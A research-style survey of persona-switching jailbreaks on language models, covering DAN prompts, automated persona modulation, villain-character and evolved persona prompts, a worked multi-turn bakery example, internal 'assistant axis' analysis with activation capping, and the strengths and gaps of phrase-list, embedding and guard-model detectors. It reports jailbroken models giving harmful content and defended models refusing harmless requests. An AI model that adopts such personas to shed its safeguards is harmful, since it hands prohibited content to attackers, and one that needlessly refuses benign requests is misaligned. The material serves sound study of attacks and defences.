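# Persona-switching attacks on language models and the defences they are meant to evade

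## What is a persona-switching attack?

A persona-switching attack is an attempt to get a language model to produce something it should withhold by repeatedly changing the identities in the conversation. The attacker might write as a nurse, then as a student, then ask the model to answer as a character in a play, while seeking the same thing each time. Many safeguards work by recognising input that resembles earlier attacks, and an attacker who keeps changing identity may never present a stable pattern to recognise. Researchers have done little to test whether this works better than keeping one good identity.

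### Chat models, refusals and guards

A chat model has no memory of a conversation apart from the text of it. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the session so far (the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and then the earlier messages and replies) and generates its next reply from all of that. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that run over several turns, write the process as

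$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

where $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $V$ is the model under attack and $H$ is the history. The model draws its reply from a probability distribution, so the same message can meet a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. And an identity that the user introduces at turn one is still in the text at turn four, whether or not anybody mentions it again.

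A language model is first trained on huge amounts of internet text, which teaches it to continue text and little else. Developers then train it on example answers and on people's comparisons of its replies, partly to make it useful and partly, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), to curb harmful output. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a hard rule, so refusal can fail on input that differs from the training examples or that puts two of its learned behaviours in conflict. NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt intended to get around the restrictions on a model's output. It classes role-play among the techniques that set a model's readiness to follow instructions against its safety training.

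Many operators therefore add a guard model, a separate model that classifies the incoming prompt, the outgoing reply or both as safe or unsafe. If the verdict is unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of these guardrails, that an attack succeeds only if the guard lets the exchange through and the main model still produces the harmful content. This limits how heavily an attacker can disguise a request, because a disguise that gets past the guard may also lead the main model to answer some other, harmless question.

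### Two identities, and a conversation in which both change

The user's claimed identity is who the user says they are. The model's assigned persona is the character or role someone asks it to play. When nobody assigns one, the model answers in its default persona, the helpful assistant that its training produced. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how a persona jailbreak shifts the model's internal state away from this default persona.

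A claimed identity makes a request seem more legitimate. A nurse has good reason to ask about doses, for example, and the model usually can't check whether the user is one. The claim can also be implicit. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated safety testing, generated test prompts from the standpoint of particular people, including a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother, and the mother's successful prompts stood out for words such as "homemade". An assigned persona applies to the assistant instead of the user, and suggests that the assistant's usual restraint doesn't bind the character it is playing. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, lists a malicious expert, a criminal and an unfiltered AI as typical roles.

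Suppose a bakery tells its chat assistant to keep its rye bread recipe secret. In the first turn, the user claims to be a customer with an allergy and asks for the ingredients and their quantities. The assistant lists the allergens but declines to give the rest. In the second turn, the user claims to be a new employee who has lost the recipe card, and the assistant declines again. In the third turn, the user makes no claim about who they are and asks the assistant to play a retired baker reminiscing about the job. The assistant does so without giving any quantities. In the fourth turn, the assistant's role changes to a cookery teacher and the user's to a pupil, and the lesson is about the bakery's rye bread.

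The claimed identity and the assigned persona have both changed more than once, but the goal has stayed the same. Turn four would look like a cooking lesson if read alone, but someone reading the whole session would notice that the customer, the employee and the pupil all wanted the same recipe.

Let $u_t$ be the claimed identity at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the assigned persona. A session contains a persona-switching attack if the pair $(u_t, a_t)$ changes at least once while the attacker pursues a single prohibited target $T$. This definition includes weak cases, such as a plain request followed by one role-play request, which changes the persona from the default to another. Cases with several changes matter more because they could leave a defence with no pattern to detect.

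### Between turns, between attempts, between sessions

An attacker can also use several personas without switching between them mid-conversation. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) gives an attacking model a set of personas, such as a curious student, a domain expert and a malicious actor, and runs an independent search for each one. Each search keeps the same persona throughout and refines its own pool of candidate prompts according to their scores. This tests the effect of trying many personas, which gives the attacker more chances to succeed even if switching between them adds nothing.

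The attacker can instead open a new session for each identity, perhaps from a new account. Each session starts with an empty history, so neither the model nor a monitor that reads one session at a time can compare the current identity with earlier ones. Li and colleagues describe a more elaborate version in which the attacker splits the goal into parts, pursues them in isolated sessions and combines the answers elsewhere.

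In the strict sense, an attack is persona-switching only if the persona changes between turns of a single session. Within a session, every discarded persona and every refusal stays in the history, so contradictions accumulate where both the model and a monitor can find them. But anything useful that an earlier persona drew out of the model also stays there, and the attacker can build on it. Separate attempts have neither this disadvantage nor this advantage, so a high success rate for fifty personas tried in parallel is not evidence of how well a conversation with fifty changes of persona would work.

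*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a borderline case. The system prompt assigns the model a personality and orders the model to keep it, and the attack gradually shifts that personality over the conversation without replacing it with another persona. This is relevant evidence about how firmly a persona holds over several turns, but not about switching.

The name "persona switching" is confusing because sources use it differently, and neither of the two usages described here requires more than one change of persona. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses "Roleplay / persona switching" to mean that the attacker tells the model once to adopt an identity. It lists escalation over several turns separately. Its example of an identity for the model is "as a security researcher", though at the start of a user's message that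 phrase would more naturally describe the user. AWS's *Common prompt injection attacks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, uses "prompted persona switches" to mean that a user replaces the persona set by the operator, such as a financial analyst, with a worse one.

Other papers use different names for this family of attacks. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, calls it role injection and identifies it by the use of an assumed identity, regardless of which identity that is. *Guarding the Guardrails* uses the phrase "impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses "persona jailbreaks" for attacks that change the model's understanding of the assistant's personality and constraints. Searching only for "persona switching" would miss most of the relevant research and return a good deal of work in which the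 persona doesn't change after the opening message.

### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

The best-known assigned persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of ChatGPT's usual rules. A student posted the prompt for it on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that it had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and later versions. DAN 5.0, which had appeared by February, added a game that penalised the model for dropping out of character. The character stayed the same throughout, and each version was a fixed text that thousands of people could paste.

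Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how often such prompts worked on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and grouped them by similarity of wording. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups, which included DAN and its close variants, and combined each with 390 questions on forbidden subjects. The prompts drew an answer 68.5% of the time from the March 2023 version, 67.1% from the June version and 10.3% from the November version.

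Without a jailbreak attached, the November version answered the same questions 41.6% of the time, about as often as in March (many of them concerned legal or financial advice, which the model often gave freely). A user who pasted in a well-known jailbreak was therefore about a quarter as likely to get an answer as one who just asked the question. The model refused even when the researchers used the defunct prompts to ask for the sum of one and one, so it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

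A fixed text is easy to block because the defender can get a copy too. OpenAI's staff can read the jailbreaks posted on Reddit, and a developer who has the text can add it to the training examples or to a filter. DAN and its variants averaged 426 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), long enough that a filter matching them would rarely block an innocent user by accident. But a block that relies on specific wording can fail when the wording changes. When Shen and colleagues put random typos into 5% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. The average over all the prompts recovered only to 38.8%, still slightly below the rate for plain questions, so rewording rescued only some of the old jailbreaks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) still used DAN in a stress test, but called it an older technique.

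Writing a new persona for each purpose avoids the weakness of copied prompts, but doing this by hand is slow. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate most of the work. A person chose a category of harm. GPT-4 then wrote an instruction in that category that the target model should not carry out, generated a persona who would gladly comply, and wrote a prompt to get the target to take on that persona.

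The researchers covered 43 categories with one instruction each. They used GPT-4 to generate five personas per instruction and three prompts per persona, for a total of 645 prompts, and sampled three replies to each prompt. The 45 replies for each instruction cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes. The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
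|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The team developed the attack on GPT-4, which also wrote the prompts, but the same prompts worked even better against Claude 2. When checked against human labels on 300 replies, the judge was right 91% of the time when it called a reply harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful replies. If those error rates held across the whole experiment, GPT-4's true rate of harmful replies would be higher, at around 59%.

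The increase shown in the table may be less dramatic than it looks, however, because a low rate in the left-hand column doesn't mean that the models were refusing. GPT-4's own safeguards kept it from writing blunt misuse instructions, so many of them were mild. One asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, which an ordinary assistant can answer without harm. Often the persona turned an innocent question into an occasion for a rant. The results by category fit this reading fairly well. Across the three models, the rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, but 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. Advice on illegal activities reached 62%, so the effect wasn't confined to opinions. But the headline increase combines cases where the persona got a model to say what it would otherwise refuse to say with cases where it got the model to speak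 in an unpleasant voice.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 are now several generations old, so these percentages are no guide to current models. The approach continued in 2025, when *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates over many rounds, to evolve persona prompts that cut refusal rates by 50–70%. Shah and colleagues showed that new personas had become easy to produce, and persona-switching depends on a supply of them. But they did not demonstrate switching, since each test placed one persona at the start and the judge scored only the first reply to the misuse instruction.

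### What the attacker and the defender have to work with

In most of this research, the attacker is an ordinary user of the chat interface who can send messages, read the replies and adapt the next message, up to some query budget, but can't inspect the model's internals or alter its training. Shah and colleagues had slightly more access, since they put their personas in the system prompt of GPT-4 and Vicuna, which a developer can write but a visitor to the bakery's website can't. The attacker also doesn't normally see a guard model's verdict, and so has to guess which layer produced a refusal.

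For the defender, the monitor's observation scope matters. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect only the current turn, those that inspect a session's full history, and those that can link several sessions. In the bakery conversation, a turn-level monitor receives four messages that look unrelated. A session-level monitor receives them together but still has to detect that they repeat the same request. If the user had opened a new session for each identity, only a monitor that links sessions could have connected the messages. Operators can also keep records by account, and NIST lists logging, identity checks and bans among the possible responses to abuse.

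The monitor is part of the deployed system, while the judge is part of the experiment and decides, between turns or afterwards, whether the attack worked. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the judge gives the output at turn $t$ a score $s_t$ for how well it meets the target $T$. The attack succeeds if $s_t \geq \tau$ for some turn $t \leq N$, where $\tau$ is a threshold fixed in advance and $N$ is the maximum number of turns. If there is a guard, the output must also get past it. Researchers have a lot of discretion in setting the threshold. Shen and colleagues counted a reply only if it answered the forbidden question, and not if it just described the subject in general terms. Shah and colleagues counted any harmful content of the relevant kind. The success rates from these two studies therefore can't be compared.

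When the assistant's persona changes during a conversation, the judge has to remember the attack's original target, because the changes make it easy to lose track of. If the assistant, as the cookery teacher at turn four, recites a standard rye recipe that anyone could find in a library, the attack has failed even though the assistant has stayed in character.

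## Why does an assumed identity change what a model will refuse?

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations. It may be hard for a model to play a character and refuse at the same time. A role may make a harmful request look like legitimate work. A persona may also move the model's internal state away from the default persona in which it learned to refuse. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests with one persona per conversation.

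### Staying in character

Suppose a user asks a model to play a gangster, then asks the gangster how to launder money. A polite refusal would break character, but a frank answer would be unsafe. NIST associates this conflict between instruction-following and safety training with role-play.

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, offer an explanation of why adopting a persona often overrides a model's refusals. In the text that models learn from, certain topics go with certain kinds of speaker, and criminal instructions rarely come from a courteous helper. Safety training then ties refusal to one particular character, the assistant. If that is right, the model should refuse less when it writes as somebody else.

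Researchers tested the attack with 40 forbidden questions about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. For each category, they used a chatbot to write a detailed biography of a criminal character, gave the biography to the model in a new session and asked the character the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave dangerous information for 38 of the 40 questions and Gemini-1.5-flash for all 40. When the researchers asked the same questions directly, GPT-3.5-turbo gave dangerous information for one and Gemini-1.5-flash for none.

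They also tried giving the model only a name to play, which helps to separate the effect of the character from the effect of role-play itself. With the neutral name "James Smith", GPT-3.5-turbo gave dangerous information for 5 questions and Gemini for 14, usually with a warning. With the most effective of the villain names that the models had suggested, the counts rose to 27 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 31 for Gemini. Role-play alone therefore had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo and rather more on Gemini, but the sort of person the name suggested mattered much more on both models. One villain's name, which began with "Dr.", worked no better than a neutral name on GPT-3.5-turbo.

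Collu and colleagues later automated the attack and ran each of 40 questions 20 times. They got at least one dangerous answer to 39 of the questions from GPT-4o-mini and to all 40 from GPT-4.1-mini. One success in 20 runs is a lenient standard, but for most questions nearly every run worked. Hate speech was the hardest category. The attack failed when the persona was a notorious real person such as Hitler, and the models tended to drop the persona when a request was too explicit. The researchers also failed to reproduce the persona modulation attack of Shah and colleagues, because the model flagged its prompts as policy violations.

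### Fewer refusals, but not always more harm

A persona can suppress refusals without being villainous. The genetic algorithm in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* started from 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, with names and backstories removed, and selected for the fewest refusals on a set of 200 harmful prompts. After 40 rounds, the selected personas were playful and whimsical rather than sinister.

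The researchers then tested the best persona on harmful requests that the search hadn't used. These are the results for GPT-4o on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection:

| What GPT-4o received | Refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| The request with the persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| The request rewritten with a plausible justification | 57.7% | 54.6% |
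| The rewritten request with the persona | 0.8% | 71.2% |

(Different models graded refusals and harm, and a reply can open with a refusal and then give the information anyway, so a row can add up to more than 100%.)

The persona almost eliminated refusals but barely changed the rate of harmful replies. For example, when a user asked a model with a whimsical persona about identity theft, it stayed in character and gave cheerful advice on protecting one's own identity. It never explicitly refused, but the user got nothing harmful. This suggests that the persona mainly removed the stock wording of refusals. The persona was more dangerous when combined with another attack, and the researchers think that it lowers a barrier, making it easier for the other attack to succeed.

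Researchers looked for the cause in a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the one request they examined, the persona shifted the model's attention from the request's sensitive words to the words describing the style. That fits the idea of competing instructions, though one example can't establish it.

The result also depends on whether personas are selected for fewer refusals or for more harmful replies, and a fall in refusals is a poor measure of a rise in harm. On a second set of 1,200 prompts, many of which already contained a jailbreak, the whimsical persona selected for few refusals raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful replies from 22.5% to 28.8%. When the researchers selected for harmful replies instead, the resulting persona, a schemer, raised the rate to 45.1%, even though it drew more refusals than the whimsical one (23.7% against 3.4%).

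### Defending against one fixed persona

The same researchers tried three simple defences against their whimsical personas. One added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to adopt a bad persona easily. Another used GPT-4o to paraphrase the persona before the target model saw it. The last was a prompt template that told the model to put safety first. The table shows how often the models refused, so higher numbers are better for the defender:

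| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, second set | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Persona, warning added | 5.0% | 6.9% | 48.5% | 18.8% |
| Persona paraphrased | 30.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Persona, safety-first template | 18.5% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

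No defence restored even half of the original refusals. The attacker in this test put the same persona prompt in front of every request to a given model, and the prompt kept most of its effect despite the defences. An attacker with such a prompt does not need to switch personas. Much of the effect also survived paraphrasing, so it does not depend entirely on the prompt's exact wording.

This evidence has some limits. None of the defences was a guard model trained on persona prompts. The table shows refusals, not harmful replies, which were rare on AdvBench when the persona was used alone. The persona was also in the system prompt, where ordinary chatbot users can't write. When the researchers moved their starting personas into the user's message, the best of them suppressed fewer refusals.

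Collu and colleagues tried to reverse the method by using a persona to defend a model. They first gave it a single upright character, but couldn't find a balance between strict versions, which refused all role-play, and looser ones, which gave out prohibited information as if there were no defence. They also told the model to reply as if a panel of experts, including a lawyer and a specialist in medical ethics, were assessing its answers.

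They tested this approach on publicly known jailbreak templates. With the defence, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 106 of the 114 templates that had worked without it, but Gemini-1.5-flash blocked only 33 of 89. The defended models were also more cautious about harmless requests. For example, they hesitated over how to make a fire until the user explained that it was a campfire. Sometimes a model seemed to lose the defensive persona as the conversation went on, so the instability that helps an attacker can also undo a persona assigned as a defence.

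### A role that makes the request look legitimate

A harmful question can also look like part of somebody's job. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) tested this on systems that break a question into tasks and research each one. Direct harmful questions succeeded 9.9% of the time, but success rates rose to between 51% and 76% when the researchers turned the questions into tasks for various professional roles.

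They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell refusing from non-refusing states. Adding a professional role to the original question moved the model's state modestly towards non-refusal, while carrying out the role's tasks moved it well across the boundary between the two. But the tasks also reworded the question, so the larger shift can't be attributed to the role alone. The modest effect of the role by itself suggests that much of that shift came from the rewording.

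When it is the user who claims a profession, the claim doesn't consistently help the attacker. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) examined how models handle questions related to eating disorders, including some in which the user claimed professional authority or said that a specialist had approved the request. Some models became more accommodating and others more restrictive. A claimed credential can also look like an attempt to get around a rule.

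### Moving away from the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* provides the most detailed evidence on what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the researchers looked for a direction in that space that separates the default persona from other characters.

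They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and jester, and asked each role the same 240 questions in several ways, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies that weren't in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies for each role, and did the same for the model's replies as its ordinary self. The axis at a given layer is then the difference between two averages:

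$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation in the default persona and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average across the roles that the model fully played. To place a new reply on the axis, they took its activation $h$ and calculated the projection $\langle h, v \rangle$, which measures how far $h$ points in the direction of $v$. A high value means that the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant, and a low one means that it resembles the state in which the model plays other characters.

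When they looked for the main way the roles differed, without specifying which one was the assistant, they found a very similar direction in all three models, so the direction wasn't just a product of how they had defined it. Reviewers and consultants were towards one end, ghosts and bards towards the other, and the default persona was almost at the edge.

An angel and a demon project about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the projection doesn't measure harm itself. In one test, a model played a role while answering an innocent question, then was asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Leaving the default persona thus seems to make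 harmful behaviour possible, and the character then affects how likely it is.

A correlation can't show that a model's position on the axis affects its replies, so the researchers also changed the position directly. They used persona jailbreaks from the dataset of Shah and colleagues, which got harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Pushing the model towards the assistant end during generation reduced harmful replies significantly. The model usually steered its answer towards something harmless rather than refusing outright. Pushing it the other way made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

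*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to have an evil character and found that jailbreaks matching that character strongly activated an internal direction for "evil", while direct harmful requests barely did. However, the paper compared persona jailbreaks that succeeded with direct requests that failed, so some of the difference may come from whether the model complied rather than from the persona.

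The axis probably doesn't explain the effect of professional roles. Consultants, researchers and lawyers are close to the assistant end, and the models often took on such roles while still describing themselves as AI. If a professional role makes a model more compliant, it presumably does so mostly by changing how the request looks, so a monitor that tracks only this axis could miss the effect.

### How ordinary requests bring the assistant back

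In one test conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who traded on inside information. Qwen's projection dropped well below the assistant's usual range, and it answered a series of unethical questions. The projection dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background, which required the model to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. After enough of these, the projection returned to the usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

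This was one conversation with one model, but it fits a broader result. In the researchers' simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, the content of the user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's replies fell on the axis. It poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before.

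In a persona-switching attack, a new persona might take effect at once, whatever came before it, but an attacker who returns to plain practical questions may bring back the assistant persona and its refusals. The simulated conversations contained no attacks, so they don't directly show either effect.

### Activation capping

If low projections make harmful replies more likely, a defender could stop the projection from going too low. *The Assistant Axis* calls this activation capping, although the cap is really a floor. At each chosen layer, the method replaces the activation as follows:

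$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed, and $v$ is scaled to have length one. If the projection is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 4, the formula adds $6v$, which raises the projection to 10. Unlike a constant push towards the assistant, this does not alter the model when it is behaving normally.

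The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which was roughly the average for the default persona. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. In the broker conversation, the capped model still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

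That is a good trade for the defender, but if attacks succeed 65% to 89% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves about 26% to 35% succeeding. The researchers also picked the best setting from many, using the same kinds of test they report results on, so it may work somewhat less well on new attacks. Only someone who can change the model's computations can apply a cap, which rules out a company that rents a closed model through an interface.

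None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. Later work suggests that the axis isn't a single fixed direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction by comparing a model's activity as an assistant with its activity in role-play, but treated it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared assistant directions across languages. On a measure where 1 means an identical direction, the match with English averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.71 for those with little. A cap calibrated in English might therefore protect speakers of other languages less well, though this would need testing.

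### A changed personality is not a jailbreak

The gradual attack in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* targets traits that the system prompt has assigned, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The attacker sends messages containing personality questions along with answers typical of the opposite character. The researchers call the method PHISH. They measured its effect with standard personality questionnaires that score five traits from 1 to 5, using this formula:

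$$\text{STIR} = \frac{100}{4|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\ d_i(P_{\text{post},i} - P_{\text{pre},i})\big)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of traits under attack, $d_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction the attacker wants, and the $P$ terms are the trait scores before and after the attack. If the attacker wants to lower agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, the attack scores 75%. A shift from one extreme to the other scores 100%.

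Across eight models, PHISH scored between 45% and 96% on one widely used questionnaire. It scored highest on DeepSeek-V3, 90% on GPT-4o, and lowest on a model trained to play fixed characters. In these tests the attacker sent all the material in one message. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the researchers spread it over several turns with five examples in each, and the target trait moved further as the turns accumulated. Other traits also moved, and more closely together than they do in people.

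The researchers tried three defences. Reminders of the original personality slowed the shift. Warnings about manipulation worked best at first but failed once the attacker had supplied enough examples. Paraphrasing was unreliable and sometimes preserved the attack.

The attack material looks a lot like the questionnaires, so part of the effect may come from the model continuing a pattern of answers. The shift was much smaller in realistic tutoring, mental health support and customer service scenarios, where it reached at most about 30%, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.

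More importantly, the study shows that a user can weaken a model's assigned personality through conversation, but it did not measure whether the model then carries out harmful requests. A tutor who becomes rude and careless is a real problem for the company that deployed it, but it may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The whimsical personas also show that a model's manner can change completely with little change in harm.

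### Two ordinary personas

Perhaps any identity makes a model less likely to refuse. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found some evidence for this while repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. In one experiment, a standard test of favouritism, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, and it sometimes declined. Bose ran the task with no persona, with one sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, and with one describing it as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement.

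The task had four versions, each run 160 times per persona condition. Across all four, the model refused 16.9% of the time with no persona, 2.1% with the agreeable persona and 3.3% with the sceptical one. One would expect an agreeable persona to refuse less, but a sceptical one to refuse more. In another experiment, which involved a burdensome request from a peer, the agreeable persona always complied and the sceptical one almost never did, so the two personas did not make the model equally compliant in general.

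Bose cautions that the refusal result comes from one model and two particular sentences. Their wording overlaps with some of the behaviour that the experiments measure, so the model may have been following instructions rather than taking on a character. Testing whether an identity alone is enough would require a persona with no traits, such as a bare name. The task, dividing points between made-up groups, is also harmless, so the personas may have removed some excessive caution, which would be an improvement. The experiment can't show that they would weaken refusals of dangerous requests.

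The "James Smith" test by Collu and colleagues is close to the missing control, and it used harmful questions. A bare name made little difference to GPT-3.5-turbo and a moderate difference to Gemini-1.5-flash, so the answer may well depend on the model. But both models are old, and 40 questions is a small sample.

### Do claimed identities and assigned personas work alike?

In principle, an identity the user claims changes what a reasonable answer would be, while a persona assigned to the model changes which character it is writing.

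The GPT-4o results in the first table above allow a rough comparison between a claimed purpose and an assigned persona. The rewritten requests gave a respectable reason for asking, such as investigating public safety in the researchers' published example. These requests produced many harmful replies, although more than half of the refusals remained. The assigned persona removed most of the refusals but produced few harmful replies. This fits the idea that a claimed purpose affects whether the model supplies the content, while a persona affects whether it refuses. The comparison is only rough because the researchers had optimised the persona specifically to reduce refusals, and the rewriting changed much more than the speaker's identity.

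What users reveal about themselves can also affect the character that the model adopts. In the simulated conversations of *The Assistant Axis*, users who confided emotional distress moved the model away from its default persona, although nobody had asked it to play a role. It isn't clear whether a claim to be a nurse or a police officer does the same, or whether it leaves the model in its default persona and only makes the request seem more acceptable.

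A direct test would use the same harmful requests and the same identity throughout, assign the identity to the user in half the trials and to the model in the other half, and compare refusals, harmful replies and projections on the axis. In the bakery conversation, the user's and the model's identities both changed, sometimes in the same turn, so if that attack had worked, it would have been hard to tell whether the pupil or the cookery teacher was responsible.

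## What do pattern-matching defences recognise, and how can a change of identity escape them?

A pattern-matching defence compares a conversation with rules or examples prepared in advance and flags it if the match is close enough. When an attacker changes identity, the speaker and usually the setting, tone and stated reason for asking change too. The harmful goal stays the same, and if the attack works, the reply contains the same prohibited content. A change of identity therefore helps the attacker evade detection only to the extent that the detector's score depends on the features that change.

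### Phrase lists

The simplest detectors search each message for fixed expressions. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, describes one that runs on a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model. It sorts suspicious phrases into weighted categories: 0.5 for attempts to reassign the model's role, 0.4 for planting instructions to use later, and 0.3 each for claims of permission from someone in authority and for testing whether the model might break a rule. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

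This kind of list matches the wording that assigns a role, whatever the role is. A direct order to become someone else matches whether the new character is a pirate or a chemist, so an attacker can't evade the list by changing only the character. The list mostly misses identities that users claim for themselves. In the bakery conversation, the user said they had an allergy and later that they were a new employee. No sensible list could include such statements, because honest people often make them. Rye bread, the one constant in the conversation, doesn't affect the score because the list has no entry for it.

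Corll tested the detector on two collections of attacks written in innocuous language, and it caught none of them. Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness in rule-based guardrails generally, which need little compute and are easy to interpret but work less well when an attack differs from known patterns.

One check in the proxy does respond to repetition. It measures the share of three-word sequences that each user message has in common with the previous one, and treats a run of similar messages as strong evidence of an attack. Suppose someone repeats a 30-word request exactly and changes only a 10-word introduction. The two messages share 28 of their 48 distinct sequences, or 58%, which is above the check's 50% cut-off. With a 30-word introduction, the share drops to 32%. So the check can detect a constant request behind a changing identity only while the request makes up most of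 the message and its wording stays the same.

### Similarity to stored attacks

A detector that compares meaning should be harder to escape than one that compares wording. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) stores the embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts and gives a new prompt $x$ the score

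$$s(x) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} f(x)^\top c$$

where $f(x)$ is the prompt's embedding, scaled to length one, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the store. The product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The detector classes the prompt as unsafe if its similarity to the nearest stored attack reaches a threshold.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends a similar design, in which operators add new attacks as they discover them, and credits it with detecting paraphrased and restructured versions of known attacks. That seems plausible for a reworded copy of a known persona prompt, but a new persona is harder to detect because the embedding summarises the whole message. A persona prompt like DAN runs to hundreds of tokens, while the question attached to it may be a single sentence,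 so the embedding mostly reflects the character. If the attacker changes the character, the message may no longer be close to any stored attack, even though the question is the same. A brief claim to be a nurse before a long request should move the embedding much less. These are predictions from how the method works, and a defender could easily measure how far the embedding moves in a given model.

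The choice of stored attacks matters too. The researchers began with 15,237 unsafe examples, removed duplicates and malformed or very short prompts, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also classed it as unsafe. The guard-model check removes mislabelled examples, but it also removes any real attack that both guards missed, which is the kind a store would be most useful for catching.

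### Guard models

A guard model learns from labelled examples and doesn't need a near match to give a verdict. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-based guardrails generalise to new jailbreaks better than rules do. In principle, a guard can learn that a request for a nerve agent is harmful whoever makes it. But if nearly all the harmful examples in its training data are openly harmful, it can do well by detecting obvious signs of harm.

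*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts that used professional framing. Every guard did substantially worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Professional framing is close to a claimed identity, so this is some evidence that a guard can miss a harmful goal when the speaker seems respectable. However, the two sets differed in more than framing, and some of the public prompts may have been in the guard's training data. A cleaner test would give the guard the same requests with and without a professional speaker.

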